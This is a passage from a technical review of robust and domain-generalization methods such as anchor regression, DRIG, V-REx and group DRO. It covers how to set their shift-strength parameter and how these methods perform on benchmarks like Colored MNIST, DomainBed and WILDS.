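Shen and colleagues say that without data from the test environment, the user must set $\gamma$ from domain expertise, just as users of other robust methods set the radius of a ball. The user compares the strongest plausible shift with the one in the training data. If manufacturers' specifications rule out monitors with noise variance above 10, the added noise variance relative to environment 1 is at most 9. The added noise variance in the training data is 1, so $1+\tau = 9$.

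This reasoning assumes that future shifts go in the same directions as past ones, and that the fitted model is the one in the theorem. Londschien and colleagues found that the second assumption matters. Their linear models also had an ordinary penalty on the size of the coefficients, and when they made it ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$ for anchor regression fell by a factor of about ten for both creatinine and lactate. They know of no explanation, and they saw no clear effect of this kind in boosted trees. In a linear model with such a penalty, a $\gamma$ derived from the expected size of the shift could therefore be far from the best one.

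A rough guess at $\gamma$ may be good enough. In Shen and colleagues' example with one input, the best $\gamma$ is 20 when the shift is ten times as strong as in training, but its risk of 0.981 is only 0.096 lower than the risk at $\gamma = 5$. In their gene data, the worst error over the test environments barely changed once $\gamma$ exceeded about 5, although the choice could still matter for particular interventions.

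### Leaving out an environment

An analyst with at least three environments can simulate deployment by training on all but one and testing on the remaining one. Bühlmann suggests leaving out one or several environments and minimizing the worst error on them. The result depends heavily on which environments the analyst leaves out and how the analyst combines their errors.

Suppose three hospitals have monitors with $s = 1$, 2 and 4, and everything else is as in the running example. If we leave out the noisiest monitor, we get the training data of the running example, and the best predictor for $s = 4$ has $\tau = 2$. If we leave out either of the others, we test the model on a monitor quieter than the noisiest one in training, which favours less extrapolation.

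| Criterion | Selected τ |
|---|---|
| Average risk over all three left-out hospitals | 0 |
| Largest risk over all three | about 1.2 |
| Risk in the hospital with the noisiest monitor | 2 |

Londschien and colleagues used the average error, which typically selected a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4 for anchor regression. They consider this range reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three they set aside as most different. Using the largest error instead can make the choice depend only on the hospital with the noisiest outcomes. Subtracting each hospital's lowest achievable risk would prevent this, but in the three-hospital example it returns $\tau = 0$, because the largest excess risk then occurs in the hospital with the least noisy monitor, where caution does not reduce risk.

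Leaving out the most extreme environment matches the purpose best, but it rests on one observation and on the assumption that the next jump will resemble the last. The selected $\tau$ also changes meaning when the analyst retrains on all the data, so it is safer to carry over the ratio of the largest added noise covered to the largest seen in training. In the rehearsal, $\tau = 2$ gave a ratio of three. With all three hospitals, the same $\tau$ covers $s$ up to $4 + 5\tau = 14$, which raises the ratio to 4.3. Keeping it at three means covering $s$ only up to 10, which requires $\tau = 1.2$ (this value matches the table by coincidence).

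### Cross-validating the difference in risk

*Causal Regularization* chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation, but replaces the usual score with the absolute difference between the two environments' risks. The analyst splits the patients in both environments into folds, fits the model on all folds but one for each $\lambda$ in a range, and computes this difference on the remaining fold. The analyst then selects the $\lambda$ with the smallest average difference across folds.

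For a fixed predictor, the worst-case risk grows by the difference in risk for each unit of $\tau$, so this difference dominates when shifts may be very strong. For normally distributed data, the paper proves that the selected $\lambda$ achieves a true difference in risk that becomes as small as that achieved by an oracle that knows the true distributions. The proof covers sample splitting, leave-one-out cross-validation, and cross-validation whose number of folds grows with the sample size.

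The guarantee concerns arbitrarily strong shifts and does not identify the best $\tau$ for a moderate one. In the running example the true difference is $b^2$, so with unlimited data the method always selects the largest available $\lambda$, even if every future monitor will have $s = 3$. If it selects an intermediate value in a finite sample, the cause is estimation error. Berarducci and colleagues, who use a convexified version of the difference, also note that sampling noise may lead cross-validation to select an intermediate value when the environments are similar, and that cross-validation may select a larger one when they differ clearly. In their simulation with a shifted target, the selected value of 9.2 corresponds to shifts 5.1 times as strong as in training, although nothing in the data indicates that future shifts will be that strong.

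A small calculation shows how much chance can matter. Let the noise in $Y$ have a slightly different sample variance in the two held-out groups, with a gap of $D$ between environment 2 and environment 1. Ignoring other sampling errors, the estimated difference in risk is

$$b^2 + D(1-b)^2 .$$

If $D = -0.04$, this is zero at $b = 1/6$ ($\tau = 3$). If $D = 0.04$, its minimum is at $b = 1/26$ ($\tau = 23$). With 1,000 held-out patients per hospital, the standard deviation of $D$ is 0.063, so gaps of this size are common with either sign. Averaging over folds makes the choice less variable but no more informative about future monitors.

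Cross-validation can still prevent very noisy estimates. The paper applied it to prices and quantities at the Fulton fish market in New York, with fair and stormy days as the two environments. In each of 1,000 resamples, the selected model had lower risk on held-out days of the week than the estimator for unlimited shifts. The paper also gives a bootstrap confidence interval, computed on fresh data, for the difference in risk. An analyst can report this interval as the growth in worst-case risk per unit of $\tau$, however $\tau$ was chosen.

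### Using data from the new environment

The new hospital can often supply patient records before it has outcomes. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the task is to predict heart rates 48 hours after admission, so the inputs arrive two days before the target. Their method, DRIG-A, uses such data to set both $\gamma$ and the environment weights.

DRIG is equivalent to least squares on an artificial second-moment matrix,

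$$J = G_0 + \sum_e \tilde\omega_e\,(G_e - G_0), \qquad \tilde\omega_e = \gamma\omega_e,$$

where $G_e$ is the second-moment matrix of $(X,Y)$ in environment $e$. DRIG-A chooses nonnegative $\tilde\omega_e$ that bring $J$ as close as possible to the new hospital's matrix. It weights the entries for the inputs by the number of unlabelled patients, and the entries that involve $Y$ by the number of labelled ones. The sum of the $\tilde\omega_e$ is then $\gamma$. The method also works without any labels.

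In the running example, the monitor reading has variance $2+s$. DRIG-A can set $\tilde\omega_2$ using readings from the new hospital, without outcomes from it. If those readings have variance 12, DRIG-A sets $\tilde\omega_2 = 9$, because each unit of $\tilde\omega_2$ adds 1 to the reference variance of 3. With equal environment weights, this means $\gamma = 18$, or $\tau = 8$, and gives the best possible predictor for the new monitor.

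The method fails if a different mechanism caused the change. A hospital with $t = 10$ and $s = 1$ has the same input variances and covariances as one with $t = 1$ and $s = 10$, so DRIG-A without labels returns $b = 1/11$ for both. In the hospital with the noisier patients ($t = 10$), this predictor has a risk of 8.27, while the best predictor, $b = 10/11$, has a risk of 0.91. The variance of $Y$ among a few labelled patients would reveal the problem, but no choice of weights could correct it, because the training environments never differed in $t$.

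DRIG-A has one adjustable number per environment, which may be too few to match a matrix with many inputs. Suppose patients have two monitors, with noise variances (1, 1) in one training hospital and (2, 2) in the other, and the new hospital has (10, 1). DRIG-A can only raise both variances together. The closest match is (5.5, 5.5), and the resulting predictor has a risk of 0.73, while the lowest achievable risk is 0.48.

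An extension called DRIG-A+ replaces the single number $\gamma$ with a matrix for the inputs and a separate number for the target, so it can stretch the training shift in one direction and shrink it in another. In the two-monitor example, a suitable matrix adds noise only to the first monitor and reaches the risk of 0.48. The analyst estimates the matrix from unlabelled patients and needs labelled ones only to estimate the number for the target. Shen and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the size of the shift and the variability of the data, DRIG-A+ has a lower expected test error than least squares fitted to the new hospital's own data when unlabelled patients are plentiful and labelled ones are scarce. However, it generally no longer recovers the causal predictor, even when the training data identify that predictor.

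On the gene data, relatively few labelled cells were enough for both methods to outperform every method trained without target data. The advantage of DRIG-A+ over least squares fitted to those cells shrank as the number of cells grew.

With enough labelled patients, the new hospital can select $\gamma$ by ordinary cross-validation. Londschien and colleagues do this while refitting the model. For linear models, they minimize the squared error on the new patients plus a penalty on the distance from the coefficients learned elsewhere, and choose $\gamma$ and the penalty strength together. They distinguish three situations. With very few local patients, the external model works best unchanged, and the local data should not influence the choice of $\gamma$. With more patients, refitting works best, and with many, a model trained only on local data does. For most of the similar databases, the local-only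 model became the best choice at roughly 10,000 to 50,000 patients.

### Setting a probability instead of a distance

Eastwood and colleagues propose quantile risk minimization, in which the analyst chooses how often the model may fail instead of how strong a shift may be. The method treats environments as random draws, so a predictor's risk in the next environment is a random variable. For a chosen probability $\alpha$, it minimizes the level that the risk stays below with probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ targets the median environment, and $\alpha = 1$ targets the worst.

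With few training environments, the observed risks give little information about rare ones. The method therefore fits a smooth distribution to them, for example by placing a small bell curve on each risk and averaging the curves. The right tail of this distribution extends past the largest training risk, which lets the method extrapolate. If the fitted distribution is normal, the objective is the average risk plus $z_\alpha$ sample standard deviations, where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. This is the standard-deviation penalty of Xie and colleagues, with a coefficient that corresponds to the probability $\alpha$.

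For two environments, the conversion from $\alpha$ to $\tau$ is $\tau = (\sqrt2\,z_\alpha - 1)/2$. Extrapolation begins only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.76. Setting $\alpha = 0.95$ gives $\tau = 0.66$, and $\alpha = 0.99$ gives $\tau = 1.15$. To reach $\tau = 8$, $1 - \alpha$ would have to be about $10^{-33}$.

These values are small because they assume a normal distribution of risks, which has a thin tail. In the running example, this means that noise variances across monitors are normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so their 99th percentile is 3.15. The two monitors, with $s = 1$ and $s = 2$, are also compatible with a log-normal distribution of noise variances that has a median of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. Its 99th percentile is 14.5, and the right choice would then be $\tau = 12.5$.

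More environments reduce this dependence, but slowly. With nine randomly drawn hospitals, there is a 63% chance that none belongs to the worst 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that with few environments, $\alpha$ still controls caution but loses its precise meaning. In a simulation with 1,000 environments and the same causal structure as the running example, each setting of $\alpha$ achieved the lowest risk at its own quantile. On animal photographs from 243 camera traps, the 99th percentile of the risk at new traps was 3.44 with $\alpha = 0.99$, compared with 4.99 for ERM.

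The probability is also valid only if the new environment comes from the same random process as the training ones. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this rarely holds, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and propose designing the data collection to satisfy the condition. One would draw 100 American hospitals at random, label their data, train with the desired $\alpha$, and deploy the model across the country.

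In anchor regression, $\gamma$ can also be interpreted through a quantile of the error. Given the anchor, the expected squared error is a constant plus the square of the mean error. If all variables are normal, that square is its average value times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that setting $\gamma$ to the $\alpha$-quantile of this chi-squared distribution therefore minimizes the $\alpha$-quantile of the conditional error. This gives $\gamma = 3.84$ for $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 6.63$ for $\alpha = 0.99$. Ordinary least squares, $\gamma = 1$, corresponds to the 68% quantile. These probabilities assume that anchor values are drawn as in training, so they do not apply to a hospital more extreme than the training distribution allows.

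### Tuning on the test environment

Trying several values of $\tau$ on the test environment and reporting the best result overstates performance for two reasons. The lowest of several noisy error estimates tends to be too low, even if all the settings are equally good. More importantly, the selected $\tau$ depends on information about the test shift that an analyst would not have at deployment. If the test monitor has $s = 10$, tuning on it selects $\tau = 8$ and gives a risk of 0.909. An analyst who tuned on patients from the training hospitals would have selected $\tau = 0$ and had a risk of 1.556.

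Evaluating on new patients from the same test hospital corrects only the first problem. It gives a valid estimate for a model calibrated to that hospital, but predicting in a hospital that supplied no data is a different task. To estimate performance on that task, the analyst must repeat the whole selection procedure without the test hospital. With nine hospitals, each serves once as the test hospital while the other eight take turns as the validation hospital. This requires 72 fits for each value of $\tau$, plus one final fit per test hospital.

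## What tests on held-out environments show

The standard way to compare these methods is to train on some environments and test on another. Extrapolation helps on such a test only if the held-out environment differs from the training environments in the same directions as the training environments differ from one another, but by more. Colored MNIST meets this condition by design, and on it V-REx and MM-REx do far better than ERM and group DRO. On photographs, satellite images and hospital data, where nobody designed the shift, neither group DRO nor V-REx reliably beats ERM.

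### Colored MNIST tuned on the test environment

The reversed-colour test environment of Colored MNIST is an exact affine combination of the two training environments, so it differs from them only in the way they differ from each other. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses Arjovsky and colleagues' settings for IRM and replaces only the penalty.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
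|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Oracle trained on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

V-REx loses 16 points of training accuracy but closes 92% of the test gap between ERM and the greyscale oracle. Group DRO gains only 5 points over ERM, as expected when the test environment lies far outside the convex hull. V-REx, IRM and MM-REx differ by at most 2.6 points, about the size of the reported uncertainties (0.9 to 2.5 points).

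These settings came from tuning on the test environment. The results therefore show that a suitable penalty strength exists, but not that an analyst could find it without test data.

### Colored MNIST in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. They argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete without such a rule. When they implemented ERM carefully, it performed as well as the best specialized methods on every dataset.

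With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, V-REx scores 52.1% on DomainBed's Colored MNIST and ERM scores 52.0%. These figures are not comparable with the 68.7% and 17.1% above, because DomainBed averages over tests that hold out each of the three environments in turn, and two of those tests do not reverse the colours.

The two-bit model of shape and colour explains the average. Suppose each training environment contributes the same amount of data and the classifier follows whichever feature is more reliable in the pooled data.

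| Mismatch in held-out environment | Mismatch in training environments | Pooled mismatch | τ needed to reach the test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% and 90% | 55% | 0.14 | 75% |
| 20% | 10% and 90% | 50% | 0 (inside the hull) | 75% |
| 90% | 10% and 20% | 15% | 7 | 10% |

The average is 53%, close to both reported scores. In the first two tests, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour is nearly useless in the pooled data and ERM relies on shape. Only the third test requires substantial extrapolation. If V-REx had scored 68.7% on the third test and about 73% on the other two, its average would have been near 72%. Its actual average of 52.1% suggests that it relied on colour in the third test, as ERM did.

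The selection rule explains this. In the third test, following colour gives 85% accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, while following shape gives 75%. Validation on this data therefore favours a penalty too weak to stop the model from relying on colour.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) also reports that several baseline methods have high accuracy in the first two environments and poor accuracy in the reversed one. When the paper adds a fourth environment with a 30% mismatch, the worst accuracy remains far below the typical one. When the added environment has an 80% mismatch instead, accuracy becomes much more even across environments. The two-bit model predicts both outcomes. When the 90% environment is held out, the pooled mismatch is 20% in the first case, which is below shape's error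 rate of 25%, and 37% in the second, which is above it. Adding one environment like the 80% one can therefore make extrapolation almost unnecessary.

### Built-in shifts beyond the original task

The risk extrapolation paper also tests three variants of Colored MNIST that combine the changing relation between colour and label with covariate shift. Depending on the variant, the training environments also differ in how common the two classes of digit are, how common particular digits are, or which of two versions of each colour appears. V-REx outperforms IRM in all three variants.

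To check whether bad settings explained IRM's failure, the researchers tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat the 50% accuracy of random guessing, while V-REx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants. V-REx can therefore succeed where IRM fails, but someone who picked settings at random would usually fail with either method.

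The paper's control experiments are less open to this objection. Agents learned to make a simulated figure walk and a simulated finger spin an object, and the researchers added spurious features to what the agents observed. They tuned the settings on a third task, in which a cart swings a pole upright, so results on the two reported tasks did not influence the settings. Over ten runs, V-REx outperformed both ERM and IRM. Covariate shift and unequal noise both arise naturally in these tasks. Unequal noise had made risk extrapolation fail in the linear simulations, but here robustness to covariate shift seems to have mattered more.

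### Interventions on genes

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on gene data with the same design as the test of synthetic environments. The model predicted the activity of one of ten genes from the other nine. The training data contained 11,485 untreated cells and ten interventional environments, one for each gene, of 100 to 500 cells each. The test environments were the 50 interventions where least squares did worst, among those on hidden genes (genes outside the ten).

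Group DRO did worse on these 50 environments than DRIG or anchor regression with a positive penalty. DRIG had a smaller worst-case error than anchor regression and did better on most environments. Shen and colleagues attribute this to changes in variance that anchor regression cannot use.

This test continues the training variation only in part. Each of the ten genes shifted in some training environment, but an intervention on a hidden gene can shift several of them at once. Suppose it shifts all ten, each as strongly as the intervention aimed at that gene did. In the notation of the robustness guarantees, the second moments of the test noise are then

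$$S_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{10} (S_k - S_0),$$

where $S_0$ belongs to the untreated cells. A mixture of the training environments multiplies the ten differences by weights that sum to at most one, so it cannot include all ten at full strength. DRIG with equal weights on the eleven environments multiplies each difference by $\gamma/11$, and therefore covers this case at $\gamma = 11$. The comparison with group DRO thus favours DRIG for a reason that the theory predicts.

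The 50 test environments were the worst cases for one baseline, so the study shows that DRIG helps where that baseline fails, but not how DRIG compares across all the interventions.

### From four American regions to one Boston hospital

The second study by Shen and colleagues uses 31 variables from intensive care records to predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission. The training data cover 784 patients from the eICU database, grouped into four regions of the United States. The test data cover 67 patients from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital that is not in eICU.

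With suitable regularization, DRIG clearly outperformed group DRO and anchor regression, neither of which improved on pooled least squares. However, these data have no reference environment, so DRIG's main ordering assumption fails. The result is evidence that the method can work without that assumption, but it does not confirm the theorem.

It is also unclear whether the Boston hospital differs from the regions in the same way they differ from each other. Its records come from another database, and differences in how databases record patients need not resemble differences between regions within one database. The samples are also small. Each region has on average 196 patients for 31 coefficients, and a mean squared error estimated from 67 patients has a standard error of about 17% of its value if the errors are normally distributed.

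### Image benchmarks

DomainBed's other datasets contain no planted shortcut. PACS consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles, TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from four camera locations, and DomainNet covers six styles. The next table gives each method's accuracy minus ERM's, in percentage points. The group DRO results and the ERM result for DomainNet come from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The V-REx result for DomainNet comes from *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), and the others come from the risk extrapolation paper.

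| Dataset | Group DRO minus ERM | V-REx minus ERM |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| PACS | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| OfficeHome | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| TerraIncognita | −2.9 | – |
| DomainNet | −7.6 | −7.3 |

On the first three datasets, the differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. On DomainNet, both methods clearly lower accuracy. One likely reason is that some styles are much harder than others. ERM scores 12% when DomainBed holds out the quick drawings and 60% when it holds out the photographs. If the drawings are also hard to learn in training, group DRO and V-REx can barely lower the risk on them, and give up accuracy on the other styles in trying to reduce or match that risk.

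Most of these results are old, and some recent papers reprint them without running the methods again. The 2025 paper reprints DomainBed's group DRO score for DomainNet next to a newer ERM score of 44.0%, which makes the gap look larger than it does in DomainBed, where ERM scored 40.9%. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) also reprints DomainBed's scores on PACS.

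Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran them again in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They trained five methods, including ERM, group DRO and V-REx, on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, in 540 runs. The next table gives their detailed comparison of ERM and V-REx, with results averaged over three sets of training settings rather than taken from the best set.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
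|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | ERM | 65.8% | 1.50 |
| OfficeHome | V-REx | 57.6% | 1.94 |
| TerraIncognita | ERM | 46.2% | 2.49 |
| TerraIncognita | V-REx | 40.5% | 2.25 |

V-REx trails ERM by 8 points on OfficeHome, but it trailed by less than one point in the older comparison, which used tuned settings. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests V-REx is much more sensitive to its settings than ERM is.

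V-REx compares better with ERM on log loss than on accuracy. On TerraIncognita it is less accurate than ERM but has a lower log loss, partly because its confidence matches its accuracy better. On OfficeHome it is worse on both measures. V-REx trains on log loss here, and the theory is about that loss rather than accuracy. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would miss the advantage on TerraIncognita.

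### Hospitals, camera traps and satellite images

Jeong and colleagues collected results on SubpopBench and WILDS. In SubpopBench, the test groups also occur in training, and only their proportions change. In WILDS, a benchmark of natural shifts, the test data come from new places.

| Dataset and measure | Test groups seen in training? | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays), worst-group accuracy | yes | 50.2% | 74.5% |
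| CivilComments (online comments), worst-group accuracy | yes | 63.7% | 70.6% |
| iWildCam (camera traps), macro F1 | no | 31.0% | 23.9% |
| PovertyMap (satellite images), worst-group correlation | no | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The macro F1 score gives rare and common species equal weight. Group DRO helps on the first two datasets, where the convex hull contains the test distribution. It hurts on the last two, where the new locations may lie outside the hull. On PovertyMap, it does worse than ERM even on worst-group performance, the kind of measure it should improve.

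On Camelyon17, the tumour detection task, models without pretraining reach 70.8% accuracy at the new hospital with ERM, 68.4% with group DRO and 71.5% with V-REx. The standard deviation between runs is 7 to 8 points, so ten runs per method are too few to tell these averages apart. Pretraining on ImageNet, by contrast, raises ERM's accuracy by 13 points.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM and two close relatives of V-REx, EQRM and RDM, but not V-REx itself or group DRO. EQRM is the quantile method of Eastwood and colleagues, and RDM matches the distributions of losses across environments. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

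| Method | Satellite images: accuracy | Satellite images: worst region | Camera traps: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| IRM | 46.7% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| EQRM | 46.9% | 28.9% | 40.8% |
| RDM | 47.2% | 29.6% | 39.4% |

On the satellite images, the training environments are years, and the test data differ in time and geography. None of the three alternatives to ERM improves accuracy in the worst region. Equalizing risk across years does not particularly protect a region that is hard in every year. On the camera traps, ERM has the highest average of the four methods, although the results vary widely between runs.

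The paper's own method, LADDER, reaches 50.2% on the satellite images and 61.7% on the camera traps. It fits a separate classifier to each training environment and weights the classifiers using unlabelled images from the new environment. ERM and V-REx do not use these unlabelled images. On the satellite images, however, LADDER scores 49.7% with equal weights, so the unlabelled images contribute little of the gain there.

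### Tables and pretrained models

Recent research on tabular data has focused on the choice of model. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five datasets without giving them the true group labels. The average worst-group score is 44.7% for a neural network trained by ERM, 46.0% for the tree-based method XGBoost, and 47.5% for TabICL, a model pretrained on many tables. All three have average scores between 72% and 74%, so most of the gap between average and worst-group performance remains even with pretraining.

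Pretrained models are also affected by new environments. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that all the pretrained models it tested did worse on shifted data. The drop was largest in predicting childhood lead exposure, where the frequency of the outcome changes. The type of pretraining data was not the main factor in robustness.

*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes group DRO and risk extrapolation as background but tests neither. The researchers removed connected regions of the input space from the training data of 40 regression datasets and tested on those regions. Their model, a sum of smooth functions of one or two inputs, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a strong tree-based method. They distinguish this "diversity shift", in which test inputs come from an unseen region, from "correlation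 shift", in which a misleading relation weakens or reverses. V-REx and MM-REx were built for correlation shift. Under diversity shift, no reweighting of the training environments covers the test inputs, so the model's smoothness matters more.

### Poor model selection

One of three possible explanations for the small gains on natural data is that the methods work but analysts choose their settings badly. This is largely correct on Colored MNIST, where V-REx reaches 68.7% accuracy in the reversed environment with its best settings, but DomainBed's usual selection rule doesn't find them.

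The evidence is weaker for natural images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also reports results with settings chosen on the test environment. Choosing them this way improves Group DRO relative to ERM by 0.6 points on VLCS, from 0.8 behind to 0.2 behind, and by 1.5 points on PACS, from 1.1 behind to 0.4 ahead.

Liu and colleagues tried a more realistic rule for deciding when to stop training, choosing the stopping point by accuracy on environments left out of additional training runs. With this rule, V-REx's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 57.2% on OfficeHome and from 40.5% to 39.9% on TerraIncognita, but the log loss of both V-REx and ERM also fell. The comparison held the penalty strength fixed, so a better penalty strength might have helped.

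Liu and colleagues prove that if two saved models disagree on some input, no rule based only on training environments can select the most accurate model for every possible test distribution. The proof uses test distributions concentrated on a single input, where some favour one model and some favour the other. A selection rule therefore needs an assumption about the shift, just as the ambiguity set does.

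Pretraining complicates the comparison further. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's protocol for not addressing the role of pretrained weights. On PACS, ERM is 97% accurate on held-out photographs but only 79% on held-out sketches. ImageNet consists of photographs, so a network pretrained on it has already been trained on the style that the photograph test treats as unseen.

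### Shifts in unseen directions

Another explanation is that the test environments differ from the training environments in ways that the training environments do not differ from one another. Affine combinations of $m$ training environments span at most $m-1$ directions. DomainBed trains on three styles from PACS, which gives two directions in a space of images with thousands of dimensions. The differences among photographs, art and cartoons may be of little use for predicting what happens when colour and texture disappear in a sketch.

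*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that robust objectives may optimize the wrong kind of robustness if the training environments are arbitrary partitions unrelated to the deployment shift. The satellite comparison illustrates this risk because its environments are years, but one of its main measures is accuracy in the worst region.

Researchers could check this explanation on any benchmark with labelled test data. If the test distribution is an affine combination of the training distributions, each model's test risk is a weighted sum of its training risks, with the same weights for every model. Researchers could therefore compute the test risks of many different models and look for one set of weights that fits them all. On Colored MNIST the weights would be 8 and −7. In the running example, an environment with $t = 1$ and $s = 10$ gives 9 and −8, while no weights fit an environment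 with $t = 4$. A good fit with a negative weight would mean that the benchmark tests extrapolation, and a poor fit would mean that the shift goes in a direction not seen in training. A good fit is only conclusive for models like those compared, so the comparison should include some models that rely on the suspected shortcuts and some that do not.

### Benchmarks in which shortcuts still help

Even a test shift in the right direction may be too weak to make a shortcut harmful. In the running example, a test monitor with $s = 3$ continues the training variation, yet ERM still has the lowest risk, at 0.84, compared with 0.85 for MM-REx at $\tau = 8$ and 1.00 for the causal predictor. At $s = 10$, ERM has the highest risk, at 1.96, compared with 0.91 for MM-REx and 1.00 for the causal predictor. Researchers who tested only on the first monitor would conclude that extrapolation is useless.

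*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. Models that are more accurate on the training distribution are usually also more accurate on the test distribution, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If the test shift made shortcuts harmful, models that exploited them should gain accuracy in training and lose it at test. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly concludes that a benchmark reliably tests for causal features if the non-causal correlations reverse at test time or become sufficiently weak.

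*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that the shortcut must be easy to isolate. Colour in Colored MNIST is a single feature that shifts strongly, which favours methods that use differences between groups or environments. The shifts in DomainBed-style benchmarks are high-dimensional and subtle. Some versions of Colored MNIST also leave little room to improve on ERM. In the version this paper uses, ERM reaches 90% accuracy on shifted data with 2,000 training images, compared with 91% for IRM and 93% for a greyscale oracle.

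An average over the test data can also hide a harmful shortcut. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models that are more accurate on the training distribution do worse. They found coherent groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set. Such a search can turn up chance patterns, but chance is a less likely explanation here because of the groups' size and the resemblance among their examples.

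This finding weakens the case that ERM is good enough, because its average accuracy can hide consistent failures. It does not yet support group DRO or V-REx, which would have to be shown to do better on the same examples, with settings chosen before anyone looks at them.
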